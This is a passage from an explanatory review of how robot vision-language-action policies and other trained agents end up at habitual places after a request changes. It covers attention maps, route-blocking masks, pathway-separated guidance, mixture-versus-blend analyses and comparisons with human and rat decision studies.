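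A separate experiment supports the division. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three of these policies without any instruction. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 98.2% of episodes, π0.5 in 56.6% and π0 in 26.8%. Without an instruction, a policy can still take its destination from the scene, but it has no object name from which to retrieve a place.

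SmolVLA and π0.5 are harder to classify, since each sometimes followed the other shortcut. The studies also conflict on π0.5. Jiang and colleagues found that after a change of request, it went for the scene's original target in 86.5% of trials, which looks like a scene shortcut, but here it mostly went to where the requested object had been in training. The choice of objects could explain part of the difference. If the requested object and the original target were trained at the same spot, both shortcuts lead to the original target. But this would explain the whole difference only if nearly all of Jiang and colleagues' object pairs were like that, because hardly any of their trials ended at a third object.

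### Attention from the object's name

π0 and π0.5 both mostly return to the old place, and both mostly follow the instruction shortcut. Zhang and colleagues looked inside them to see whether either policy still connects the object's name to the object.

These networks turn image patches and words into tokens, which are lists of numbers. In each layer, a token takes in information from other tokens in proportion to attention weights. The researchers measured the weight from the words of the object's name to the image patches that show the object, then divided it by the average weight across all the image's patches. A ratio of 1 means the object's patches get the same attention as the average patch.

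Averaged over nine objects in new places, the value was 6.38 for π0.5 and 0.79 for π0. When the instruction named a different object in the scene, π0.5's value fell to 1.30, so the high value came from naming the object, not just from the object being conspicuous. In one example, when a wine bottle moved to a new position, the share of π0.5's name attention on that position rose from 0% to 30%.

The difference arose before either policy had seen the LIBERO tasks. Both start from PaliGemma, a model trained on images and text, whose attention also moves with the object. The base version of π0.5, trained on general robot data, keeps this pattern, but the base version of π0 does not.

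π0 may have no usable link between the name and the moved object, while π0.5 has that link but usually goes to the object's old place anyway. When π0.5 received a new request in a training scene, attention from the object's name was 4.5 times the image average on the requested object and 2.3 times the average on whatever stood where that object had been in training. But the gripper closed on the requested object in only 2 of 200 episodes.

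That result is also a reason to be careful with attention maps, because anyone who used this one to predict the arm's destination would nearly always have been wrong. Attention weights show where a token takes information from, not what the network does with it. They can also mislead when a researcher examines only a few cases. Jiang and colleagues illustrate π0.5 with a scene in which the request changes from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the name's attention stays on the tomato sauce. Zhang and colleagues tested five objects in more detail, and BBQ sauce was the only one whose own name consistently failed to single it out, so an example with butter might have suggested the opposite conclusion.

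A better test is to change only the requested object's name and measure how much the image tokens change, as Zhang and colleagues did. The tokens showing the two named objects changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the rest of the image in π0.5, but only 0.4 to 0.5 times as much in π0. The name therefore alters how π0.5 represents the relevant part of the image, although this doesn't show that the change affects how the arm moves.

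### Blocking two routes from instruction to action

In π0.5, the instruction can influence the movement by two routes:

- **The image route:** image tokens take in information from the instruction, and action tokens, from which the network computes the movement, then take in information from the image.
- **The direct route:** action tokens take in information from the instruction itself.

The researchers blocked each route with a mask. If s_ij is the score that determines how much token i takes from token j, the attention weight is

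α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

The mask sets exp(s_ij) to zero for the blocked pairs in every layer. The image and the instruction don't change.

Blocking the image route should reduce the number of reaches if the policy uses the moved object's location, and leave it unchanged if the policy locates the object but never uses that information. If the direct route favours the old place, blocking the direct route should increase the number of reaches.

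Zhang and colleagues ran 200 episodes with moved objects in each condition. In two of the five tasks, the requested object had moved to a spot where other tasks had their targets. A close there could be another habit, so the reaches in this table leave those cases out:

| Blocked route | Reached moved object | Old place | Other habitual place | Elsewhere | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
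| None | 29 | 119 | 14 | 38 | 15 |
| Image | 0 | 112 | 33 | 55 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 41 | 34 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 74 | 36 | 8 |

Blocking the image route eliminated the reaches, so information about the moved object was already affecting the arm. Blocking the direct route more than doubled the reaches and roughly halved the returns to the old place. It also raised the number of completed tasks from 15 to 81. (There are more completed tasks than reaches because 40 of the 41 closes at the other habitual place were in fact on the requested object.)

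Simple competition between the two routes doesn't explain the whole table, though. If the routes were the only influences, blocking the image route should have made the gripper close at the old place more often, but it closed there slightly less often. With both routes blocked, no information from the instruction can reach the action, yet the gripper still closed at one of the two habitual places in 160 of 200 episodes. The scene alone must be enough to send the arm to a familiar spot, so π0.5 appears to have a scene shortcut in addition to the instruction shortcut.

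In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked. In a repeat with the image route blocked instead, it reached the object in 213 of 250. Either route is usually enough when the object is in its training place, so a researcher who tested only familiar scenes could easily conclude that the direct route hardly matters. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, had earlier blocked the direct route on the original LIBERO tasks and found almost no loss of success on three of the four suites.

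π0 responded differently. Blocking its direct route changed nothing: 198 of 200 closes were at the old place, compared with 197 before. Blocking its image route sent 72 closes to the other habitual place, where there had been none, but produced no reaches by the strict count. In π0.5 the direct route carries much of the pull toward the old place, whereas in π0 the image route seems to matter more for the choice between old places. The two policies therefore differ in how they arrive at the same wrong spot, as well as in whether they can find the object.

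### What a mask can establish

Blocking a route shows that the policy's behaviour depends on it, but not what information it carries. To find out, Zhang and colleagues gave the action tokens one instruction and the image tokens another. In the alphabet soup task, the gripper closed at the soup's old place in 29 of 50 episodes when the direct route carried the soup instruction, compared with 9 when it carried another object's instruction or none. In the orange juice task, when the direct route carried a second object's instruction, 16 of 50 closes were at that object's training place, up from none. This is good evidence that the direct route can carry a remembered place, though it comes from only two tasks, and in each task only one of the two instructions had this effect consistently.

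The routes are also less separate than their names suggest. The instruction's tokens take in information from the image before the action tokens use them, so the direct route could carry the object's current position as well as its old one. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) supports this possibility. It copied internal activity from one run into another at the start of an episode and located the target's position in text tokens as well as in π0.5's image tokens.

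Information can get around a mask too. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, notes that nearby tokens can copy the content of a question and pass it on. Blocking the direct read therefore measures only what that read adds to the information leaking through other tokens. In π0.5, blocking just the object's name on the direct route left reaches at 30, compared with 64 when the researchers blocked the whole instruction. A similar leak could explain this, since the other words may already carry information about the name. Alternatively, reaching for the old place may depend on the whole sentence.

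A mask also changes more than the route it blocks. Attention weights must add up to 1, so if 20% of a token's attention weight was on the instruction, blocking it multiplies the token's other weights by 1.25. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) acknowledges that such interventions are not "ecological", meaning the network never works this way in normal use, and that they can miss influences spread over many connections. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study of how a model chooses among named options, partly addresses this problem by blocking other kinds of connections in the same layers as a control.

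Shi and colleagues' results show that the effect of a single mask can be misleading. When they blocked the exchange between image and instruction in π0.5, success on the Long suite fell from 93.5% to 0%. When they also stopped the action tokens from using the instruction, success was 71.5%, close to the 71.6% that Fang and colleagues measured on that suite with no instruction at all. The policy could do most of these tasks from the scene alone, so the 0% doesn't show that the exchange is essential. A likely explanation for the 0% is that instruction tokens cut off from the image gave the action tokens misleading information.

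Zhang and colleagues have better grounds for their main conclusion. They confirmed that each mask removes the intended route without leaks, and blocking the direct route left behaviour in familiar scenes nearly intact. Damage to the network is also unlikely to help an arm find more moved objects. The fall from 29 reaches to 0 is weaker evidence on its own, because a damaged policy would also miss the object. However, blocking only the object's name on the image route had the same effect.

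### Strengthening one route and weakening the other

The same masks can correct the policy while it runs. π0.5 generates a movement by starting from random noise and adjusting it in ten steps, and the network predicts the direction of each adjustment, called the velocity v. Zhang and colleagues compute it three times: normally, with the main camera's image tokens blocked from the object names, and with the action tokens blocked from the instruction. Subtraction gives the effect of each route:

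v_g = v − v(image route blocked)

v_d = v − v(direct route blocked)

Pathway-separated guidance then replaces v with

ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d

The researchers set a to 5 and b to 1. The policy's weights don't change, and nobody has to give it the object's location.

An older method, counterfactual action guidance, strengthens the instruction as a whole. Fang and colleagues compute the movement with and without the instruction, then exaggerate the difference:

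ṽ = v(no instruction) + ω·(v − v(no instruction))

Strengthening the whole instruction works if the instruction's overall effect is in the right direction. Suppose positive numbers mean movement toward the moved object. The image route contributes +1, the direct route contributes −3, and without an instruction the arm would stay still. The normal velocity is then −2. With the recommended ω of 1.5, strengthening the whole instruction gives −3, so the arm moves faster toward the old place. Separate guidance adds five times the image route's contribution and cancels the direct route's, which gives −2 + 5·1 + 3 = +6, so the arm moves toward the moved object.

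Something like this seems to have happened with the alphabet soup. Whole-instruction guidance reduced reaches from 21 of 50 to 5 of 50, and most first closes were on the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place. But the same guidance raised reaches for the orange juice from 14 of 50 to 47 of 50. Both results fit the earlier experiment. There, the soup's instruction drew the arm to the soup's old place through the direct route, while the orange juice's instruction had no consistent effect of this kind.

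On the Object suite with moved objects, the two methods compare as follows:

| Method | Reached moved object | Completed task | Success on the original LIBERO suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 22.0% | 16.6% | 96.7% |
| Whole-instruction guidance | 26.6% | 16.4% | 87.7% |
| Pathway-separated guidance | 52.6% | 40.8% | 95.2% |

The researchers chose a and b partly on episodes that they also used for evaluation, which could inflate the gain. The gain was smaller but still large on episodes that shared no task or starting state with those used for selection, with reaches rising from 18.2% to 42.5%. But separate guidance isn't always better. In the part of Fang and colleagues' own benchmark where the instructions name different objects in the Spatial scenes, whole-instruction guidance produced slightly more reaches (41.9%) than separate guidance (38.8%).

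The same policy can fail in the same way for different reasons, depending on the object. Without guidance, π0.5 never reached the moved chocolate pudding or the moved BBQ sauce in 50 episodes each. With separate guidance, it reached the pudding 24 times but still never reached the sauce. Of the two names, only the pudding's had singled out its object in the image.

### What more paths can reveal

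These results also support the first view. When the direct route was blocked, π0.5 reached the moved object in at least 35 episodes where it had failed with the route open, given the same starting state and random noise. The information needed to reach the object must have been available in those episodes, but something carried by the direct route outweighed it, so two influences opposed each other in the same movement.

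But it doesn't support the claim that detours reveal such an opposition. The first close records only the destination, so the arm could have gone straight to the old place in all of those episodes while the image route was pulling the other way. π0 also showed no sign of this opposition, since it made the same error without any measurable pull toward the moved object.

Supporters of both earlier views can reply that the third view relies too heavily on a single path, since nobody has to infer a cause from one rollout. Well-chosen changes to the environment or the request make rival explanations predict different destinations. Langosco and colleagues, for example, made CoinRun's end wall permeable to separate "move right" from "go to the wall". Suppose that, after the request is changed, each of two shortcuts leads to its own place 95% of the time and to the other's place 2.5% of the time.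 One rollout that ends at either place then shifts the odds between the shortcuts by a factor of 38, whereas the position test would not shift them at all.

This reply is largely right. The researchers found the split among the six policies from behaviour alone. Behaviour also gave an early sign of the difference between π0 and π0.5, since only π0.5 sometimes reached the moved object. It even differed between the pudding and the sauce when the moves were smaller. With the objects moved 11 to 13 cm, π0.5 reached the pudding every time and the sauce half the time.

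Such tests show which inputs the destination depends on, but only among the explanations someone thought to compare. A policy could base its destination on the scene in the five tested cases and on the instruction in all others, and no result from those five cases would rule this out. Researchers reasonably reject such rules as needlessly complicated, but the paths themselves don't show that the rules are wrong.

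Behaviour also reveals little about how a network computes its actions. Two policies that give every action the same probability in every situation will produce the same paths in any test, however differently they compute them. That difference doesn't matter for predicting what an unmodified agent will do, but it matters for repair, because guidance that strengthens a policy's link between name and object can't help where the link is missing. RSS, a retrained version of π0.5 with its own form of guidance, had the opposite pattern of success, reaching the BBQ sauce in 49 of 50 episodes and the chocolate pudding in none. The sauce had moved to another habitual place, so habit may have contributed to that success too.

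## Does an intermediate path show a blend of goals or a mixture of separate choices?

In a blend, both goals influence the agent's movement at once, so a single path can run between them. In a mixture, each path leads toward one goal or the other, and only an average over many paths falls in between. Researchers can easily miss this difference because they often report averages.

Suppose an agent can move in any direction through open space, with the commanded goal at a heading of 0° and the habitual location at 90°. If 50 rollouts start at 0° and 50 start at 90°, their mean heading is 45°, the same as if all 100 had started at 45°. The average path is the same diagonal in both cases, although in the first case no rollout went near it. More rollouts would make the estimate of 45° more precise but wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

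This averaging error also distorts comparisons. If a change to the scene raises the number of rollouts that set off toward the commanded goal from 50 to 60 of 100, the mean heading falls from 45° to 36°. Ten rollouts switched to the commanded goal and the other 90 stayed as they were, but the change in the mean makes it look as if every path had turned 9° toward the command.

The simplest remedy is to plot the heading of every rollout in a histogram and look for two humps. A common numerical check is the bimodality coefficient:

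b = (skewness² + 1) / (excess kurtosis + 3)

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and excess kurtosis measures how heavy its tails are compared with a normal distribution. The bimodality coefficient b is 1 for two equal spikes, 0.33 for a normal distribution and about 0.555 for a flat one. The usual cutoff is 0.555, but it misses many real mixtures. If half the rollouts come from one normal distribution and half from another, with centres three standard deviations apart, the histogram has two clear humps but b is only 0.49.

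### A staircase from coin flips

A single peak in the distribution of headings can also be misleading. Suppose the agent in the earlier grid examples moves up or right with equal chance at every step. After eight steps, 71% of its rollouts have a heading between 31° and 59°, and fewer than 1% have gone straight to either goal. Every move takes the agent nearer to one goal and farther from the other, so no single step is a compromise, even though the resulting staircase path looks like one.

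Here is how this policy compares with two others over the first eight steps:

| Policy | Mean heading | Headings of single rollouts | Average number of turns | Chance of moving up at (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses a goal at the first step | 45° | Half at 0°, half at 90° | 0 | 100% |
| Flips a coin at every step | 45° | Mostly 31° to 59° | 3.5 | 50% |
| Steers along the diagonal | 45° | All at 45° | 7 | 0% |

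The heading after one step can't distinguish the coin-flipping policy from the policy that chooses once, because both start with action probabilities of 50% up and 50% right. They first differ at the next square, so researchers should record action probabilities along the whole path, not just at the decision point.

In a maze, paths alone can't show whether an agent is blending goals or choosing between them. The action probabilities that Mini and colleagues mapped can be evenly split at a fork, but every rollout has to take one branch because there is no corridor halfway between them. A robot arm's path can look like a blend even when the policy is making separate choices, because the motors smooth out rapid changes of direction. A policy that chooses randomly between two directions many times a second could produce a nearly straight diagonal. For an arm, the movements the policy requests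 are therefore better evidence than the gripper's path.

### Curved mouse paths toward a competing word

Psychologists have argued about the same question since Spivey, Grosjean and Knoblich tracked the computer-mouse movements of 42 students in *Continuous attraction toward phonological competitors* (2005). Each student saw two pictures in the upper corners of a screen and heard a word naming one of them. In half of the trials, the two names began alike, as "candle" and "candy" do. The word came 500 milliseconds after the pictures, by which time most students were already moving the cursor straight up.

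When the names were similar, the average path was longer (30.4 cm instead of 26.7 cm) and stayed between the pictures for longer. Because this could be an averaging error, the researchers measured the area between each path and a straight line, standardised the areas for each student and pooled them. The bimodality coefficient was 0.381 for similar names and 0.366 for different ones, both well below the cutoff for bimodality. They concluded that the competing word pulled each movement a little.

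A low coefficient is weak evidence, but the two distributions also had practically the same shape after their means and variances were made equal. This is harder to explain if a separate group of detours appeared only when the names were similar. However, the analysis left out trials in which the student clicked the wrong picture (8.9% of trials with similar names and 2.5% of the others), and a complete wrong choice was most likely in those trials.

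Another objection is that a late decision would also produce a curve. Van der Wel and colleagues showed in a simulation that two separate commands, one straight up and one toward the target, produce a similar path if the motor system smooths them together. Spivey, Dale and colleagues (2010), in *Do Curved Reaching Movements Emerge From Competing Perceptions?*, replied with a model in which two movements run at the same time:

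position(t) = w(t) · reach to target + (1 − w(t)) · reach to competitor

The weight w starts at 0.5 and rises to 1, more slowly if the names are similar. Both models produce curves, so the reply cites an experiment by Kukona and colleagues for which the models predict different paths. The target was directly above the start, with a similar-sounding competitor to one side. Both of van der Wel's commands would point straight up, but the paths curved toward the competitor.

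The reply also describes a case where separate commands fit better. People had to click a green square, and in a few trials a different square turned green after the cursor had started moving. About 90% of those trials produced sharply angled paths. People therefore seem to produce both kinds of path, depending on the task.

### Types of path that the average hides

Wulff, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Movement tracking of psychological processes*, give a clear example of how an average can hide separate types of path. Sixty people classified 19 animals by moving a mouse to one of two answers. Some animals were typical of their class, while others, such as the whale, were not. The researchers matched each correct path to the most similar of five standard shapes:

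| Shape of path | Typical animals (744 trials) | Atypical animals (320 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the answer | 68% | 52% |
| Mildly curved | 16% | 12% |
| Strongly curved | 7% | 12% |
| To the wrong answer first, then a sharp turn | 7% | 18% |
| Two sharp turns | 2% | 8% |

Atypical animals mainly changed how often people made each kind of movement. Paths with sharp turns rose from 9% for typical animals to 25% for atypical ones, and straight paths became less common. Smooth curves, mild and strong together, made up about 23% of paths in both groups. Averaging the paths in each group would hide this pattern and make it look as if atypical animals pulled every movement slightly toward the wrong answer.

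Matching paths to standard shapes can create categories where none exist, because it would sort even a continuous range of curves into five groups. Wulff and colleagues' plot of all the paths is better evidence. It shows two dense bands, one straight to the chosen answer and one by way of the other answer, with some paths in between. They recommend looking at such a plot before averaging and warn against relying on tests for two humps, since these data seem to contain at least four types of path.

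The task was different from the one in the word experiment, so these results don't overturn the earlier finding, but they make it much harder to treat a curved average as evidence of a blend.

### Reaching before the target is known

Even when a single path goes between two targets, the person may not be combining two plans. In "go before you know" experiments, people see two possible targets and must start reaching before they learn which is correct. They often aim between the two. The prevailing explanation, supported by work from Chapman, Gallivan and their colleagues, was that the brain prepares a movement to each target and averages the two movements.

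*Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals* (Wong and Haith, 2017) tested a different explanation. Aiming between the targets is a sensible hedge only if the hand is moving slowly enough to correct its path in time. Participants reached for targets 20 cm away and learned which was correct after moving 4 cm. They had to move slowly in some blocks and quickly in others.

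To estimate the share of intermediate movements, the researchers fitted a mixture to the initial directions. With x as the direction measured from the midline between the targets, and N as a normal distribution with the given centre and variance, the model is

p(x) = θ · N(x; 0, σ₁²) + (1 − θ)/2 · [N(x; m, σ₂²) + N(x; −m, σ₂²)]

The first term describes movements down the middle, the others describe movements toward the two targets, and θ is the intermediate share. (Researchers could fit the same model to an agent's headings. In the opening example, θ would be 0 for the split rollouts and 1 for those at 45°.)

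These are the results of the first experiment, with 16 people:

| Hand speed when the target was revealed | Intermediate movements | Success of intermediate movements | Success of direct movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20–0.30 m/s | 75.6% | 74.5% | 48.3% |
| 0.40–0.50 m/s | 15.7% | 34.9% | 44.7% |

People mostly aimed between the targets when it helped and mostly stopped doing so when it didn't. Perhaps some moved slowly because they were undecided, but the share of intermediate movements also differed between the blocks with slow and fast instructions, so indecision can't be the whole explanation. If averaging were an automatic first response, intermediate movements should have become more common when ten other people had less time to prepare, but they didn't. Several people never made any.

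*Grip force when reaching with target uncertainty provides evidence for motor optimization* (Nashed, Diamond and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a middle path comes from averaging two sideways plans or from a single plan for the middle. People held an object that required a strong grip if they moved it to either side but only a light one if they moved it straight ahead. Averaging should therefore produce a strong grip on the middle path, while a single plan should produce a light one. The researchers, who included Gallivan, concluded in favour of a single optimised plan.

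But hedging doesn't explain every intermediate reach. *Motor planning under uncertainty* (2021) discusses an experiment in which the target sometimes jumped shortly before the person moved. After jumps of 45°, people reached between the old and new positions, and after jumps of 135° they reached directly for one or the other. The target's location was no longer uncertain by the time they moved, so the paper argues that they had added a correction to the old plan rather than hedged.

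An agent with an old goal and a new command has the command from the first step, so it has nothing to gain by waiting. An intermediate path is therefore often more plausibly explained as an old movement followed by a correction than as hedging. Hedging would still make sense if the camera couldn't see the target clearly at first, or if training had often revealed the goal late. A researcher can check the first possibility by making the target clearly visible from the start. If the intermediate paths then disappear, they were probably hedges.

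### Averaging in imitation learning

Artificial policies can blend movements for a much simpler reason. Suppose that half the demonstrations go right, (1, 0), and half go up, (0, 1), from the same observation with the same instruction. A policy trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average:

½ · (1, 0) + ½ · (0, 1) = (0.5, 0.5)

The average heading is 45°, which nobody demonstrated. If there is an obstacle in the middle, the arm hits it. Researchers can also look for a drop in speed, since the average has a length of only 0.71 and the arm should therefore move more slowly than in any demonstration. If 90% of the demonstrations went right, the heading would be about 6° and could be mistaken for ordinary error.

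Flow-matching policies such as π0.5 can commit to one movement although they also learn by squared error. At each stage of refining the random noise, the network averages only over demonstrated movements that fit the partly refined one. Suppose the demonstrated movements are +1 and −1, equally common, and the noise comes from a standard normal distribution. When refinement has gone a fraction t of the way and the current value is a_t, the weight on +1 in the average is

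P(+1 | a_t) = σ(2t · a_t / (1 − t)²), where σ again turns log-odds into a probability

At t = 0 the weight is 50%. For a_t = 0.3 it is 77% at t = 0.5 and over 99.99% at t = 0.8. The network's first step is a blend, but the finished movement is close to +1 or −1, depending on the noise. Diffusion policies, which also refine noise into movements, can similarly settle on one option. Real networks only approximate this behavior, so some movements may still fall in between.

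Such a commitment lasts only until the policy generates its next stretch of movement from new noise. If the choice is still evenly balanced then, the arm may switch sides, like the coin-flipping agent on the grid.

An unsuccessful experiment by Chen and colleagues may illustrate the problem. They trained π0.5 on Object scenes and on copies of those scenes mirrored from front to back. The copies required different movements but looked too similar to the originals to tell apart. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. A policy that chose one of the two movements at random and stuck to it should have succeeded about 47% of the time. The lower rate could mean the arm switched between movements or blended them, although worse grasping would also explain it.

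### Hybrids and substituted images

Chen and colleagues labelled only 5 of 381 rollouts as hybrids, which is good evidence that π0.5 rarely stitches familiar tasks together. It is weaker evidence against blends, because annotators had no label for a path midway between two targets. They would probably have called such a path an approximate match or a collapse.

A path can also bend between two places even when the arm is heading for only one object. In nine of the rollouts, the researchers swapped two objects and shifted them slightly. Each time, the arm adjusted its path to follow the object now near the usual place, not the one named in the instruction. This adjustment could look like a partial turn toward the requested object if the path is measured against the original positions.

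Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, tested a VLA with images that conflicted with its instructions. They trained it on short movements with instructions such as "move upward to approach the target", then changed the image while keeping the instruction and the robot's state fixed. They measured the direction of the predicted movement in 100 cases per condition. Similarity in the table is the cosine of the angle between the predicted and demonstrated movements, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction.

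| Image | Movement on the instructed side | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The one paired with the instruction | 98% | 0.95 |
| None | 63% | 0.16 |
| Another image from the same scene | 66% | 0.37 |
| From a movement in the opposite direction | 35% | 0.03 |

With the conflicting image, 65% of movements went to the wrong side, so the image pulled the policy away from its instruction. An average similarity near zero could come from a blend of goals or from opposite movements that cancel out.

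The two measures together allow a rough check. If 35 movements had gone exactly the right way and 65 exactly the opposite way, the average similarity would have been −0.30. The actual average was 0.03, so the wrong-side movements must have had an average similarity of at least −0.49, which corresponds to an angle of about 120° rather than 180°. This makes a mixture of only those two movements unlikely. It doesn't establish a blend, though, because some of the 65 could have gone straight the wrong way while others went sideways.

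Opposite directions are also a poor choice for detecting blends. An equal blend of up and down is no movement, so any small error determines the measured angle. It would be better to use instructions at right angles and plot the length and direction of every predicted movement.

### Where an agent without memory keeps a commitment

A policy of the form π(· | o_t, l) doesn't store its decisions, so it can stay committed to a goal only if its earlier moves have brought it to a state where it makes the same choice again.

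Suppose the log-odds of moving up rather than right on the grid are y − x, the agent's height minus its distance to the right. The first choice is even. After one step up, the chance of another is 73%, then 88%, then 95%. About 60% of rollouts go straight to one of the two goals, compared with fewer than 1% for the coin-flipping policy. Both policies lack memory and start with an even choice, but under this one the first move makes another in the same direction more likely.

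Moving the agent mid-run tests whether it has stored a destination or is responding to its current position. After four steps up, this agent is at (0,4) and has a 98% chance of continuing upward. If a researcher moves it to (4,0), it has a 98% chance of going right, toward the commanded goal. An agent that had stored the habitual location as its destination would turn back toward it. A more careful version takes two agents, one heading for each goal, moves both to (4,4) and compares their action probabilities. Any difference must come from something they retained from before the move.

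The mouse network has no memory, so the answer is known in advance. Robots need more care because an arm may still be moving or holding an object, and many VLAs generate several movements at once and carry out some of them before taking a new observation. Those queued movements briefly commit the robot to a course, so the researcher should clear them first. Starting fresh rollouts from the new position also helps, in case the unfamiliar position itself changes the behaviour.

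The second test changes the command and leaves the agent where it is. The right comparison is again a fresh rollout from the same state with the new command. If the policy has no memory and no queued movements, the two rollouts should behave alike. If both continue with the old task, the current state is enough to keep the agent on that task. This may be why a new instruction barely influenced π0.5 at step 20 of the mid-rollout tests described earlier.

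Changing the command at several different steps would also help distinguish a blend from a mixture. If both goals influence each movement, individual rollouts should turn partway toward the new goal, at an angle that depends on when the command changed. If the agent selects one goal at a time, each rollout should either turn fully toward the new goal or continue toward the old one, and the timing should change only the proportion that turn. The estimated influence of 0.45 at step 60 of the tests on π0.5 could mean that every movement turned a little less than halfway, or that 45% of rollouts switched completely.

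## What pauses and late corrections show

An agent may stop at a fork, or start toward its old goal and then turn back, because two goals are competing. If so, it pauses where the two attract it about equally and turns where one attraction overtakes the other. But agents also pause because they don't know the way, control their movements badly or need time to plan. They can turn late because they have only just come close enough to an object to adjust to its position.

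### Rats that look both ways

The idea that hesitation marks conflict draws heavily on the work of the psychologist Edward Tolman. *A Robotic Approach to Understanding the Role and the Mechanism* describes his experiment, in which rats chose between a black door that led to a reward and a white door that led to an empty room. While they were learning, the rats turned their heads from one door to the other as if considering which to choose. Tolman described this as conflict-like behaviour and called it vicarious trial and error, because the rat seems to try each option without walking to it.

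According to *The hippocampus and exploration*, Tolman distinguished three phases. At first the rats chose at random and didn't look back and forth. They often looked back and forth while their choices were improving, and stopped doing so once they chose almost perfectly.

This order makes it hard to treat a pause as a sign of an old habit, because the rats hesitated most while they were still learning and least when the habit was strongest. They also had the same goal throughout, the reward, and were unsure only which door led to it. A trained rat whose reward has moved is a closer parallel to an agent with a new command, and such a change can make rats look back and forth. Even then, the rat may be working out where the reward is now, without being drawn to the old place.

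The neuroscientist David Redish argued in a 2016 review, *Vicarious trial and error*, that rats deliberate at choice points. Some of the evidence comes from place cells, neurons that are normally active when the animal is at a particular spot. When a rat pauses, the cells for spots farther along one path can become active in sequence, followed by those along the other, as though the rat were imagining each outcome. This is good evidence that a paused rat considers more than one route, but both routes may serve the same goal.

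Hasz and Redish (2018), in *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats*, scored how much rats paused and turned their heads in a task with two choice points in a row. At the first choice point, the scores formed two clear humps, one for laps when the rats looked back and forth and one for laps when they didn't. A higher average can therefore mean that the rats hesitated on more laps rather than longer each time. The scores were higher on eight of the first ten laps than on laps after the 50th, while laps 10 to 50 showed no significant difference.

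At the second choice point, the behaviour increased only after the task had taken an unexpected turn, which suggests uncertainty more than a pull between two destinations. (The original abstract had the trend at the first choice point backwards, and Hasz and Redish's *Corrigendum* (2018) changed "increased" to "decreased".)

Evidence from people comes somewhat closer to a conflict. In *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*, people moved through a virtual environment and accepted or skipped offers. They paused longer and turned farther when an offer was close to the lowest value they would normally accept. They did the same when they acted against their preferences, for example by skipping a kind of offer they usually took.

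A person acting against a preference resembles an agent going to a commanded goal instead of a familiar one from training. But it is unclear whether acting against a preference causes wavering or the reverse, since someone who wavers long enough may end up making an unusual choice.

*Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts* counts a halt only if the person also looks around, turning by more than 10 degrees per frame. A robot arm that merely stopped wouldn't qualify. That seems right, because a stop alone has too many possible causes.

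### Habits that appear under time pressure

A conflict can also exist without visible hesitation. Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, had people practise linking symbols to responses for four days, then changed the links. People learned the new links easily, but when they had to respond within roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds, they often gave the old response.

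The researchers explain this with a model in which the symbol automatically triggers preparation of the habitual response, and the intended response replaces it a little later. Suppose the old response is ready after 300 milliseconds and the new one after 600. Someone who must respond at 450 milliseconds gives the old response, while someone who responds at 800 gives the new one and shows no sign that the old one was ever ready.

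This is the best evidence here for the first view, because the old response and the new one compete for the same movement. It also shows that a smooth, correct path doesn't rule out competition before the agent starts to move. But hurried people also make random errors, so the old response has to be compared with other wrong responses. If time pressure increases all wrong responses equally, the extra errors reflect haste rather than habit.

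### An agent that paces while it plans

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues studied a trained network that carries information from each step to the next. The agent sometimes walked in a small circle without touching a box. It lost 0.1 points for every step, so the circles looked like a mistake.

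The researchers recorded 13,702 of these cycles on levels of medium difficulty, most of them starting within the first five steps. They suspected that the agent was gaining time to plan, and the rewards make this plausible. Finishing a level earned 10 points and a four-step circle lost 0.4, so circling made up for that loss on average if it raised the chance of finishing by 4 percentage points.

To test the idea, the researchers gave the network six thinking steps at the start of a level, during which the picture stayed the same and its chosen moves had no effect. This removed about 75% of the early cycles. In a second test, when the agent was about to begin a cycle, they replaced it with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps. In most cases, the agent evidently needed the extra time rather than the movement.

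The researchers could also read the planned box movements from the network's activity. At the start of a cycle, the plan was 51% accurate, compared with 68% at the same point in other episodes, and it then improved about 60% faster per step. This is weaker evidence than the result of replacing the cycles, because a poor plan has more room to improve.

Some circles are not useful. The researchers think a small fraction are accidental. The agent also circles until time runs out after it has made a level unsolvable. The same movement can therefore have different causes, even within one agent.

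A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), located the plan more precisely. In the network's path channels, high activity at a square means that a box or the agent will later move from there in a particular direction. When the researchers erased what 59 of these channels carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, while erasing 37 channels of other kinds lowered it by 10.5%. The plan therefore depends on information that the network stores, which explains why waiting helps.

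The network extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the target squares. If a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and remove its last few steps, which lets another route emerge. Where routes conflict, the stronger ones suppress the weaker ones. So when an agent pauses, it can be because routes to the same goal are competing. If one of those routes passed a familiar place, a researcher could easily mistake this for a conflict between goals.

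### Pauses without thought

Pausing helps an agent only if it carries information from one step to the next. The mouse network has no memory, so it makes no progress on a decision while the mouse stays on a square. The length of a pause depends only on the probability of staying put. The average pause is four steps when that probability is 80%, and about a tenth of a step when it is 10%.

An even split between left and right can also make this mouse walk back and forth, as the Sokoban agent does. The mouse's pacing results from the split and resolves it only by chance.

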